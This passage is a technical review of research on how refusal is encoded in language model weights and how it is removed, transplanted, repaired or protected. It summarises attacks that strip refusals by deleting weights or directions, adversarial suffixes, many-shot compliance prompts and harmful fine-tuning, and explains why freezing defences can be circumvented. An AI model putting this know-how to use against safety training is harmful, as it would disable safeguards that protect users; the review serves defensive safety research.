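Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tested whether the strongest directions of the weight change produce refusal. They aligned Llama-2-7B using DPO on 22,500 to 65,600 preference examples, and made similar models from Mistral-7B. They then added only the k strongest directions of each matrix's change to the base model. GPT-4o mini rated the answers to 100 harmful AdvBench requests on a five-point scale, and the attack success rate (ASR) was the share with the most harmful rating. Six directions per matrix brought the ASR to zero for the Llama model with the most alignment data, and three were enough for the other models they tried.

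This test transplants patterns instead of individual weights, and it supports the claim that the strongest directions are enough to produce refusal. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, six directions take about 49,000 numbers to specify, or 0.3% of the number of weights. But the test had no matched control, such as six weaker directions scaled up to the same strength. It also measured only attack success rate, so a reduced model that produced nonsense would have passed.

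Perin and colleagues also measured what happened to these directions when they fine-tuned the Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their measure is

R = ‖UₖUₖᵀM‖ / ‖M‖

M is the total change from the base model, and Uₖ contains the u patterns of the k strongest directions from alignment. Multiplying by UₖUₖᵀ keeps only the part of M that lies along those patterns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The table gives the results for k = 10, averaged over all matrices.

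| Alignment examples | R before fine-tuning | R after | After ÷ before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 | 32% |
| 45,000 | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 15% |

Squaring R gives a share of the squared change, so before fine-tuning the ten strongest directions held roughly 15–22% of it. That is a lot for ten directions out of about 4,000, but most of the change was in the other directions. The ASR figures are also rough, since *LoX* gives 53% for the first model in one table, 47% in another and 33% in the text.

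Perin and colleagues interpret the fall in R as fine-tuning wearing away the safety directions, and they built a defence that strengthens those directions in advance. But R also falls when fine-tuning adds an unrelated change, because that increases ‖M‖. For the last model in the table, an unrelated change about one and a half times the size of the alignment change would lower R from 0.387 to 0.218 even if the safety directions stayed fully intact. A change of that size is plausible, since the fine-tuning used ten times the learning rate of the alignment training. This explanation would also fit Guo and colleagues' finding that a few safety examples can restore lost refusals.

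### Small changes across many neurons

Research on how DPO makes a model less toxic gives another reason not to expect a few weights to be decisive. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes an experiment that trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every block of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

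The MLP neurons that promote toxic words were almost unchanged. (A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers in the MLP step, together with the weights leading into and out of it.) Many small changes in earlier layers together kept these neurons from activating. Multiplying the input weights of seven of them by ten brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. The model's toxicity thus depended on weights that had barely changed, which a ranking by size of change would probably have missed.

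Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that quieting toxic neurons accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. In the original model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most closely associated with toxicity to their average values after DPO. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO itself lowered it to 0.241. Across four models, these neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction.

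The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons shifted toward less toxic output, and most of the others shifted toward more toxic output. A score that ignores the sign of a change would not distinguish the two groups. Avoiding toxic continuations is a different problem from refusing harmful requests, though, and refusal may depend on fewer neurons.

### Layer rankings and the half-reset test

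Even if the important changes involve many weights, they could be in particular matrices. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, looked for such matrices by fine-tuning Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B on three instruction datasets. Once training had settled, they multiplied the change in each matrix by an adjustable factor between 0, which restores the base values, and 1, which keeps the full change. They then trained these factors to keep the error low while limiting how many matrices kept their changes, and ranked the matrices by these factors. The matrices ranked as important for different datasets overlapped by about 90%.

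This overlap is less impressive than it sounds because Shi and colleagues counted the top 75% of matrices as important. Two random selections of that size would share 75% of their members on average, or 60% if overlap is measured as the number in both selections divided by the number in either. The agreement beyond chance suggests that the ranking depends partly on the model and not just on the data. But none of the three datasets was about safety, so the matrices ranked as important may be the ones most useful for learning to follow instructions.

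In *HFT*, Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) undid half of the change from the base model without ranking parameters. In every layer of Llama 2 chat 7B, they returned two of the four attention matrices, chosen at random, to their base values. They did the same with two of the three MLP matrices in half of the layers and one in the other half. The model kept most of its general abilities and recovered much of the factual knowledge it had lost during alignment.

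They repeated the test on a Llama 2-7B model that they had fine-tuned themselves. Fine-tuning had raised its average score on six benchmarks of ability and knowledge from 34.4 to 41.0, and the reset lowered it only to 40.4. Keeping a random half of the change therefore preserved about nine tenths of the improvement, so the change contains a lot of redundancy, at least for these abilities. The benchmarks did not include harmful requests, and refusal could well be more fragile.

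### Refusal in base models

Some of what an aligned model uses to refuse may come from pretraining. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found that base models refuse more often than is usually assumed. The base version of Llama-3-8B refused 55% of harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and that of Qwen-2.5-7B refused 61%, although Qwen refused only 35% of those in another collection.

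Yu and colleagues then looked for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals without the others. They count each row of an MLP matrix as a neuron. Without changing the weights, they used 100 harmful requests to train a mask that selects neurons. The training favored small selections where the selected neurons alone refused and the remaining neurons alone complied. The resulting circuits contained under 1% of the neurons and refused every harmful request in a separate test, which did not check whether they also refused harmless requests.

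The stronger evidence comes from switching the circuit off, because Yu and colleagues compared this with switching off the same number of random neurons in each matrix. The table shows percentages for HarmBench, where Llama-Guard judged the attack success rate (ASR).

| Model | Measure | Intact | Without circuit | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 55.4 | 0 | 37.7 |
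| Llama-3-8B | ASR | 48.4 | 91.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals | 61.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ASR | 32.7 | 88.7 | 64.2 |

In Llama, switching off the circuit nearly doubled the attack success rate, while switching off randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. In Qwen, switching off random neurons produced more than half the increase seen with the circuit, which suggests that much of the effect may come from damaging the model in general. Each model was tested with only one random selection, so it is hard to know how typical either control was.

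Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B supervised safety training and searched for the circuit again at successive checkpoints to see how alignment changes it. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. After several checkpoints, the overlap with the base model's circuit was about 0.60. This is weak evidence that training adapted an existing mechanism, because each search started from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint, which favours similar results. Independent searches at a single checkpoint overlapped by only 0.26 on average, though chance would give less than 0.01. The same model therefore contains several different sets of neurons that can produce refusals.

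If refusal partly predates alignment, ΔW can't show all of it. Alignment training can also produce new refusals by changing different sets of neurons. Yu and colleagues restricted supervised safety training to either the circuit's neurons or an equal number of random neurons. For Llama-3-8B, the ASR on HarmBench fell from 50.3% to an average of 5.5% with the circuit and 20.3% with random neurons, so training random neurons still eliminated more than half of the harmful answers.

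### Similar changes from unrelated training

Altaf's controls show that the shape of ΔW reveals little about what a model learned. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B separately on Wikipedia text and Python code, each in the same amount as the instruction data. The strongest direction held 4.0% of the squared change for Wikipedia and 3.8% for Python, compared with 4.2% for instruction data. The change was most concentrated for Wikipedia text with its words in random order, at 9.0%.

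In a second control, Altaf used DPO to train one model on real preferences and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them, which left nothing consistent to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about the same as guessing. Yet the two weight changes were the same size, and their strongest directions held 5.8% and 5.7% of the squared change. The preferences did affect the direction in which the weights moved. The changes from two runs with real preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.084, compared with 0.040 between a real run and the swapped one.

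Subtracting the wrong base model can still give a normal-looking result. Altaf found that the main public release of the OLMo 2 1B base model was unrelated to the released fine-tuned model, with a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. Yet the difference between them was about as concentrated as the change from the correct base checkpoint.

Most of the evidence from comparing weights is correlational. In *LoX*, models whose safety directions stayed more prominent generally kept more of their refusals, but they had also received more alignment training, which could explain both. Only removing or transplanting the weight changes can show which ones produce refusals.

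## What happens when the identified weights are removed or transplanted

Most deletion experiments set the top-ranked weights to zero instead of restoring their base values, so they also erase whatever those weights did before alignment training.

### Deleting weights from Llama 2

Wei and colleagues ranked the weights in the 7- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama 2 by SNIP score on refusals. They excluded those also important for following ordinary instructions and set the rest of the top-ranked weights to zero. They then gave the models 100 AdvBench requests in three ways: as a normal user would, with an adversarial suffix (a string of characters optimised to weaken refusals), and without the usual chat format, drawing five answers per request. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of requests that got no stock refusal phrase.

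Deleting under 3% of the smaller model's weights raised the ASR to nearly 100% in all three settings. Average accuracy on six benchmarks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. Because the benchmarks offer two or four options per question, guessing would average about 0.375, so a model that scores 0.5 has lost roughly two fifths of its advantage over guessing. In the suffix and altered-format settings, deleting under 1% of the weights was enough to compromise the model, and accuracy stayed above 0.53.

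When Wei and colleagues skipped the exclusion step, the refusals also disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Many of the answers that replaced refusals may just be incoherent, so this result is more informative about the overlap between safety and general ability than about refusal itself.

Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for safety with the top 5% for ordinary instructions and found that the two sets overlapped more in the attention matrices than in the MLP matrices. This suggests that refusal is easier to separate from general ability in the MLP matrices.

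They got their cleanest result by deleting directions instead of individual weights. They ran refusal examples through the model, collected each matrix's outputs, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which those outputs were strongest. Deleting just the strongest of about 4,096 directions lowered accuracy to 0.38. They then found the strongest directions for ordinary instructions too, and subtracted only

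(I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

from each matrix W. Πˢ keeps the part of the output that lies along the safety directions, and I − Πᵘ discards whatever lies along the directions that ordinary instructions use. With six safety directions and 96 protected utility directions, the ASR was 71% for normal requests, 97% with the suffix and 91% with the altered format. Accuracy was 0.58, the same as for the intact model, so general damage is an unlikely explanation here.

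The parts of a model that can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones aren't necessarily the parts that refusal depends on. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads, and more than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate. But deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers removed fewer refusals than deleting the weights chosen by SNIP and set difference, at any given level of remaining ability.

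### Refusal in newer models

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the refusal deletion on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and up to 1 to a specific, compliant one, so gibberish scores low. The three models' average scores on plain harmful requests rose from between 0.03 and 0.10 before the deletion to between 0.66 and 0.69 after it, so the models were giving usable answers and not just failing to refuse. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell by about five percentage points in the two smaller models.

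They next tested whether the deletion had to cover the whole model. They deleted the chosen weights only within a run of consecutive layers, and shortened the run as long as the effect persisted. The table gives the shortest run they found for each model, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Shortest run | Score, all layers | Score, run only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11–15 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
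| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 24–29 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 40–46 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Five to seven layers were enough to reproduce the full effect. This is good evidence that refusal passes through a narrow part of the network, although other layers could still be necessary. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) places the final step much later in the network. According to its causal analysis, early layers detect harm, late MLP layers pass on a signal, and a small set of neurons in the last layer allows or blocks the answer. The two accounts are compatible if refusal happens in several steps, since disrupting any one of them would stop it.

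Orgad and colleagues also reduced refusals by deleting about 2,600 times fewer weights. They chose weights that make harmful answers less likely, instead of weights that make refusals more likely. The refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 85% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 4% in Qwen2.5-14B, and trivia accuracy barely changed.

In Llama, the smaller and larger sets overlap by only 0.02%, which Orgad and colleagues describe as near zero. That may be misleading because the sets differ so much in size. For their other comparisons, they divide the number of weights in both sets by the number in at least one. If they did the same here, the overlap could not exceed about 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, and 0.02% would mean that it contained about half.

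### Deleting the ability to produce harmful answers

In their main experiment, Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that a model depends on to write a harmful answer once it has stopped refusing, rather than the weights that make it refuse.

They first removed refusal from each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They computed SNIP scores on those answers but kept each score's sign. A negative score means that deleting the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. They took the weights with the most negative scores, excluded those the model needed to follow ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero in the original model. These were only 0.0005–0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

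The table shows StrongREJECT scores before and after the deletion under three attacks. The second attack fills the prompt with 256 invented exchanges in which the assistant complies.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
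| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Part of this is just extra refusal. Llama's refusal rate rose from 85% to 99% on plain harmful requests, and from 2% to 70% on harmless questions about personal finance. The Qwen models mostly apologised and then answered. Benchmark performance fell less, with trivia accuracy down four points in both Llama and Qwen2.5-14B.

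To separate the two effects, Orgad and colleagues also deleted the refusal weights and started each answer with a compliant opening. Llama then scored 0.35 on the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 0.67 when only the refusal weights were deleted. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46. On AdvBench requests, which come from the same collection as those used to choose the weights, the best settings cut the scores by 92–97%. The deletion therefore directly impairs the models' ability to produce harmful answers, but much of that ability can remain on new requests.

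The matched controls are strong. Deleting random weights of similar size, in equal numbers from each matrix, changed nothing. Deleting the next weights in the ranking reduced harmful answers, but by less than deleting the identified weights. Deleting weights chosen using answers about one kind of harm, such as malware, also affected unrelated kinds, such as hate speech. Factual recall behaved differently. When Orgad and colleagues targeted it with the same method, the ability to produce harmful answers declined at roughly the same rate as recall.

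Alignment training seems to make these weights easier to separate. When deletion was allowed to lower trivia accuracy by at most five points, it cut the aligned Llama's harmfulness by 92% and the base model's by 47.5%. In OLMo 3's released checkpoints, with refusal also deleted and a ten-point limit, the reduction was 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 94.1% after DPO, which suggests that the weights become easier to separate during DPO. But DPO came later, so more training in general could be responsible, and Orgad and colleagues say that a controlled experiment would be needed to tell.

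Unlike refusal, harmful answers did not depend on a short run of layers. In Llama, the shortest run that reproduced the effect on harmful answers was half the model's layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough.

Fine-tuning the model on 30 harmful examples largely restored its deleted ability to write harmful answers. Some of the recovered answers had the right format but no usable content, and a judge model rated them less useful than those of a model with all its weights. So the deletion seems to disrupt how the model writes harmful answers without erasing most of the knowledge behind them.

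### Transplanting aligned weights

To find out which weights are enough to produce refusal, Zong and colleagues copied parts of aligned models into matched models that lacked the safety training. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the reasoning model it came from. The other was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-tuned model built from its chat version, so the weight change in this pair also includes Meta's instruction training.

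They tested refusal on three collections of harmful requests: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. From each they kept 30 requests that the aligned model refused and the other model answered. They identified refusals by reading every answer themselves instead of relying on refusal phrases. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 after they transplanted all the attention matrices or all the MLP matrices.

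| Requests | RealSafe, attention | RealSafe, MLP | Llama, attention | Llama, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

The MLP transplants produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention transplants in every comparison. But the RealSafe model has about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so the MLP matrices of four layers are about as large as the attention matrices of all 28. A four-layer MLP transplant can therefore serve as a rough control for size.

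On a larger set of 100 harmful requests, Zong and colleagues found that the attention transplant produced 8 refusals, and the seven possible four-layer MLP transplants produced between 4 and 13. Attention produced about as many refusals per weight as a typical part of the MLP. The full MLP transplant produced 61 refusals, so most of the transferable refusal is in the MLP, but this may be largely because the MLP contains most of the weights.

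The aligned MLP weights produce 61 refusals and the aligned attention weights produce 8, for a total of 69. The complete aligned model had refused all 100 requests when the researchers selected them, so the other 31 refusals presumably depend on having both sets of aligned weights together. Splitting the model by depth gives a similar total of 68, with 24 refusals from the first half of the layers and 44 from the second.

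Zong and colleagues compared depths by dividing the MLP into blocks of four layers and running a greedy search. They first transplanted the block that produced the most refusals, then repeatedly added the block that increased refusals the most. They ran one search for each combination of model pair and request collection, and layers 8–11 came first in all six.

This agreement is weaker than it sounds. In the Llama pair, layers 8–11 alone produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30. No block in that pair produced any refusals on SGXSTest, so a tie-break that counted other safe answers decided the choice. In the RealSafe pair, layers 8–11 tied with four other blocks on SGXSTest. On the set of 100 requests, they produced 13 refusals and layers 20–23 produced 11, a gap that could easily be chance. The consistency across searches still favours the middle of the network, but no four-layer block accounted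 for much of the behaviour alone.

Adding more aligned weights didn't always help. On TwinPrompt, the model gave 24 refusals out of 30 with six RealSafe blocks but 19 with all seven, and with all seven it also refused more harmless requests. Five of the six searches had at least one such drop. Zong and colleagues conclude that a block's effect depends on which others are already in place.

Some of the drops in refusals may be noise, because the models' output is partly random. The model with all seven blocks is the same whatever order the researchers added them in, yet three tests of it on 30 harmless requests gave 3, 3 and 6 refusals. On the larger set, adding the seventh block lowered refusals from 64 to 61, which is well within that kind of variation.

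### Repairing fine-tuned models

A transplant can also go into an aligned model that has lost its refusals. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed this as a repair that a fine-tuning service could apply after a customer's training run. They aligned Llama-3-8B with LoRA adapters, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, 5% of them harmful. A safety classifier then rated 56.6% of the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe.

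The repair compares the fine-tuned adapter with a safer reference adapter. It marks the 20% of reference entries that matter most for safety, finds the layers where the two adapters differ most on those entries, and overwrites the marked entries in those layers with the reference values. This reduced the unsafe share to 20.4% and left accuracy on the sentiment task unchanged. Across training sets with 1% to 30% harmful examples, the repair reduced the average unsafe share from 61.1% to 22.8%.

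Overwriting entries chosen by SNIP or Wanda reduced the unsafe share to 30–31%, while overwriting randomly chosen entries reduced it only to 46.1%. The random control achieved a little under a third of the full method's improvement.

The replacement values do not come from the original aligned model, however. Yi and colleagues exaggerate its safety training first:

Wₑ = Wₐ + β(Wₐ − W₀)

W₀ is an adapter after supervised safety training, Wₐ is the adapter after further preference training, and β is 0.9. The formula moves the weights almost as far again in the direction that preference training had moved them. This exaggeration made the repair much more effective. After fine-tuning on news classification, the repair lowered the unsafe share from 55.7% to 44.4% without the exaggeration and to 29.9% with it. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the share fell from 53.2% to 41.5% without it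 and to 25.1% with it. More than half of the benefit therefore came from making the model safer than it had been before the attack, and the rest came from restoring the old values.

Repairing layers 8–11 reduced unsafe answers the most, which fits the transplant results of Zong and colleagues. It also substantially lowered accuracy on news classification, so the new task depended on those layers too.

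### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If deleting a few weights or neurons can stop a model from refusing, a developer might train it to depend on more of them. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called distributed safety alignment (DSA). They score each neuron in the MLP, meaning each number that enters the down matrix, by how much they estimate that switching it off would make refusals less likely. They then switch off the top 8,000 and train the model to refuse without them. At each training step, they also switch off a random 15% of the other neurons so that refusal does not come to depend on a new small group. They include ordinary examples in the training data to protect general ability, and turn all the neurons back on when training ends.

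To test the result, they ranked each trained model's neurons again and switched off about 3,700 of them. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests Qwen2.5-7B answered unsafely, as judged by Llama-Guard with human review. SafeNeuron is an earlier method that also tries to reduce a model's reliance on a small group of safety neurons.

| Version | All neurons on | About 3,700 off |
|---|---|---|
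| Original | 14 | 279 |
| Standard safety training | 0 | 245 |
| SafeNeuron | 0 | 183 |
| DSA | 0 | 9 |

The DSA model still answered harmless requests with those neurons turned off, and its mathematics score did not fall. But spreading achieves less than the table suggests. When Xie and colleagues trained on refusals without one or both of the disruptions, between 21 and 38 attacks succeeded. So ordinary supervised training on their data had already removed most of the vulnerability, and the disruptions removed most of the rest.

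A second test more directly supports the idea that DSA spreads refusal across more neurons. Xie and colleagues repeatedly switched off the neurons that refusal depended on most at each step, until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the DSA model, out of roughly 530,000. The fixed amount must be fairly modest, because in a related test the DSA model answered only 39 of the 313 requests unsafely with 10,191 neurons off.

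DSA gave Qwen2.5-7B almost no protection against an attack that removes a single direction linked to refusal from the model's internal vectors. The attack succeeded on 299 requests with the original model and 289 with the DSA model. In Llama-3.2-3B, DSA cut successes from 133 to 17. The attack may still work on Qwen because its refusal neurons, however many there are, push the internal vectors in much the same direction, so an attacker could cancel their combined effect without finding any of them.

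Xie and colleagues did not test DSA against fine-tuning, which doesn't need to find the refusal neurons either.

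## Freezing individual weights during fine-tuning

A set of weights that refusal needs may still offer no protection when frozen, because a fine-tuning attack can change all the others.

No published study seems to have frozen the weights that alignment training changed most and then attacked the rest of the model. The closest experiments used other rankings. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores, but they don't specify whether they used SNIP or Wanda scores for this experiment. Poppi and colleagues used SIL, which multiplies a weight's change during an attack by its gradient. Qi and colleagues used ESI, which relies on a judge model's safety ratings. Another experiment froze whole neurons, ranked by how much their activations vary.

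Freezing the weights that changed most might also slow an attack just by blocking weights that move easily in any training run, whether or not they matter for safety. A good control would be to freeze the weights that moved furthest in an unrelated training run.

### How a freeze slows an attack

In the simplest kind of training, each step changes a matrix W by −ηG. G contains the gradient of the training loss for every weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Freezing adds the mask M, which is 1 for each frozen weight and 0 for the others:

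W ← W − η(1 − M) ⊙ G

The first-order approximation behind the importance scores also gives the effect of this step. Without a freeze, the loss falls by about η times the sum of all the squared gradients. With a freeze, only the trainable weights contribute to the sum. If the frozen weights carry a share f of the squared gradient, the loss falls 1 − f times as fast, and the same fall takes

1 / (1 − f)

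times as many steps. Suppose the frozen weights carry 60% of the squared gradient. The others still lower the loss at 40% of the original rate, so the attack needs 2.5 times as many steps. To make it take 100 times as many, the frozen weights would have to carry 99%.

An attacker who controls the learning rate could instead multiply it by 2.5 and take the same number of steps. To first order, a freeze therefore slows an attack just as a lower learning rate does. The approximation gets worse as training continues, because the gradients change as the weights move. A trainable weight that had little effect on the loss at the start may have a larger effect later.

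Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, and both weaken the effect of a freeze. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so weights with large and small gradients move by roughly similar amounts. The fall in the loss then depends on the sum of the gradients' sizes rather than the sum of their squares. Suppose four weights have gradients of size 5, 1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the defender freezes the first. That weight accounts for 96% of the sum of squares, so simple gradient descent would need about 25 times as many steps for the same fall in loss. But it accounts for only 79% of the sum of sizes, so Adam would need about five times as many. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient, so a defender has to mask the whole update and not only the gradient.

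Fine-tuning can work around scattered frozen weights especially easily, because each output of a matrix depends on a row of thousands of weights. For example, if two of the inputs are 1 and 2, training can raise the output by 0.1 by adding 0.1 to the first weight or 0.05 to the second. If the first weight is frozen, training can still change the second. One trainable weight can correct the output for only one input vector at a time, but a row with a thousand trainable weights can generally produce any chosen outputs for a thousand input vectors. With some weights frozen, the changes to the others may have to be larger and may have more side effects on other inputs.

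### Freezing the top-ranked weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, while freezing a growing share of the model's top-ranked weights. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage, measured by checking the answers to 100 AdvBench requests for refusal phrases.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
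|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.61% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 19.22% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 28.83% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.05% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.27% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

The odd-looking percentages probably come from freezing 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of the weights in the layers' matrices, which contain about 96% of this model's weights. If so, even the largest freeze would leave about 1,230 weights trainable in a row of 4,096.

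With 100 examples, freezing almost half of the model made no difference. Freezing two thirds lowered the ASR by five points, or five answers out of 100, which could easily be chance. With ten examples, freezing clearly helped. It lowered the ASR from 53% to 34% with 48% of the weights frozen, and to 23% with 67% frozen.

The smallest freeze may be the most informative. Wei and colleagues had removed most of this model's refusals by deleting 2–3% of its weights, all of which were in the top 8% of their rows by safety score. If they used the same scores for freezing, the smallest freeze covered all of those weights, yet it barely lowered the ASR after fine-tuning on ten examples, from 53% to 52%.

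The larger freezes seem to have delayed the attack. With two thirds of the weights frozen, 50 examples brought the ASR to 85%, compared with 53% from ten examples and no freeze. So with the freeze, the attacker needed less than five times as many examples to reach 53%.

The experiment had no matched control in which a random two thirds of the weights were frozen. Random freezing might have helped just as much at ten examples, which would mean the safety ranking contributed nothing. The missing control matters less for larger numbers of examples, where freezing gave hardly any protection.

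Because the ASR depends on refusal phrases, some of the answers that Wei and colleagues counted as successful attacks may have been useless. If so, the attack is less dangerous than 94% suggests, but the freeze is no more effective.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism. They connect this with *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, which found that DPO made GPT-2 less toxic by bypassing its toxic neurons without removing them. Fine-tuning might bypass refusal in the same way, but Wei and colleagues' experiment shows only that the attack still works, not how it works.

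### Freezing the weights that an attack used

Poppi and colleagues tested the idea of new routes more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples in one language, for one pass at a learning rate of 0.00002. They counted an answer as a violation only if Llama-Guard-3 and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B both classified it as harmful. This is stricter than looking for refusal phrases, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of Wei and colleagues.

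Poppi and colleagues found that training in one language removed refusals in all the others they tried. After English training, Qwen's violation rate rose from 0% to 50.8% on English requests, from 0% to 48.6% on Chinese ones and from 3.4% to 42.5% on Arabic ones. Qwen's English MMLU score rose slightly, from 67.3% to 69.5%. They conclude that the attacks left general ability intact, although Qwen's Bengali score fell from 50.5% to 42.0%.

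To find out which changes mattered, they copied the attacked values of some weights into the original aligned model. Copying the top 20% of weights by SIL score was enough to roughly match the violation rate of the fully attacked model. But the attack had trained all the weights, so this result doesn't show that an attack limited to those 20% would have found the same changes.

Poppi and colleagues made the same comparison with two other scores, SNIP and the size of the weight's change during the attack. Both required copying more weights to produce the same violation rate. The result for size is the closest published evidence on ranking by size of change, and it suggests that the gradient adds useful information. But it concerns changes made by an attack, which may be easier or harder to rank than those made by alignment training.

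The copied weights were fairly specific to harm. When Poppi and colleagues copied weights chosen using harmless instructions instead, the model stayed safe. The weights chosen with harmful data also made a Llama-3.1 model that other developers had fine-tuned in Turkish less safe, though Turkish was not used to select them. Copying them in raised the violation rate from 2.9% to 19.4% on Turkish requests and from 0.9% to 25.7% on English ones.

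For the freezing test, the researchers selected the top 20% of weights separately for each of five languages and froze the weights that appeared in all five selections. These made up nearly 20% of all weights in Llama and about 9% in Qwen, because the selections overlapped much more in Llama. The researchers chose the weights after observing the same attack on the same model, an advantage no real defender would have.

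They then repeated the attack on the remaining weights, used SIL to select the most important changes, and copied those into the aligned model. The table shows Qwen's violation rates (%) after English-language attacks.

| Language of requests | Aligned model | Fully attacked model | First selection copied in | Selection after freezing copied in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 50.8 | 31.7 | 30.5 |
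| Italian | 6.1 | 50.2 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 0.0 | 48.6 | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| Bengali | 9.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 30.8 |
| Arabic | 3.4 | 42.5 | 23.8 | 17.5 |

The new selection did nearly as much harm as the old one, with an average violation rate of 23.6% compared with 25.6%. These rates are for the aligned model with part of the attack's weight changes copied in. The experiment shows that training still made damaging changes to the weights that weren't frozen. It doesn't measure how much the freeze slowed the attack, because Poppi and colleagues give no rate for the whole model after the second attack.

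They also present the lack of overlap between the two selections as evidence for alternative pathways. It is not evidence, because the overlap would have been zero even if the second attack had failed. A frozen weight cannot change, and SIL gives any unchanged weight a score of zero.

In Qwen, the share of the weights selected for each language that was common to all five languages rose from 45.8% before the freeze to 99.9% after it. Poppi and colleagues take this as a sign that few safety-related weights remained to choose from. If so, it's surprising that the remaining ones could do almost as much harm as the originals.

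"Alternative pathways" could mean two things. Training might build a new mechanism elsewhere in the model that overrides refusal, or it might alter the same mechanism by changing other weights in the same rows, as in the example with two inputs. The second seems likely when the frozen weights are widely scattered and make up only 9–20% of the total. Comparing how attacks with and without the freeze changed the layers' outputs would be a better test than comparing which weights changed, because different weights would change in either case. If the outputs changed in much the same way, the pathway would not really be new.

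### Freezing whole neurons

Freezing whole neurons prevents some of this substitution, because all the weights leading into a frozen neuron stay fixed. Training can still change the neuron's inputs by altering earlier layers, or outweigh its output by altering other neurons.

Researchers scored each MLP neuron and attention channel in Llama-2-7B-chat by how much its activation varied over a set of texts, scaled by the size of its outgoing weights. They calculated one score on safety data and another on ordinary data, then deleted units to check what those units did. About 1.3% of the units seemed to matter only for safety and about 13% only for general ability, while about 15% were redundant. The other 70% or so contributed to both.

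The smaller of the two freezes covered the safety-only units and the top 6% of the shared ones, or about 7% of the model. The larger covered all the safety-only and shared units, or about 72% of the model. The training data was either Alpaca or Dolly, another public collection of ordinary instructions. The table gives ASR as a percentage, judged by refusal phrases for AdvBench and by Llama Guard for HEx-PHI.

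| Training data | Test requests | Before training | No freeze | About 7% frozen | About 72% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | AdvBench | 0.2 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
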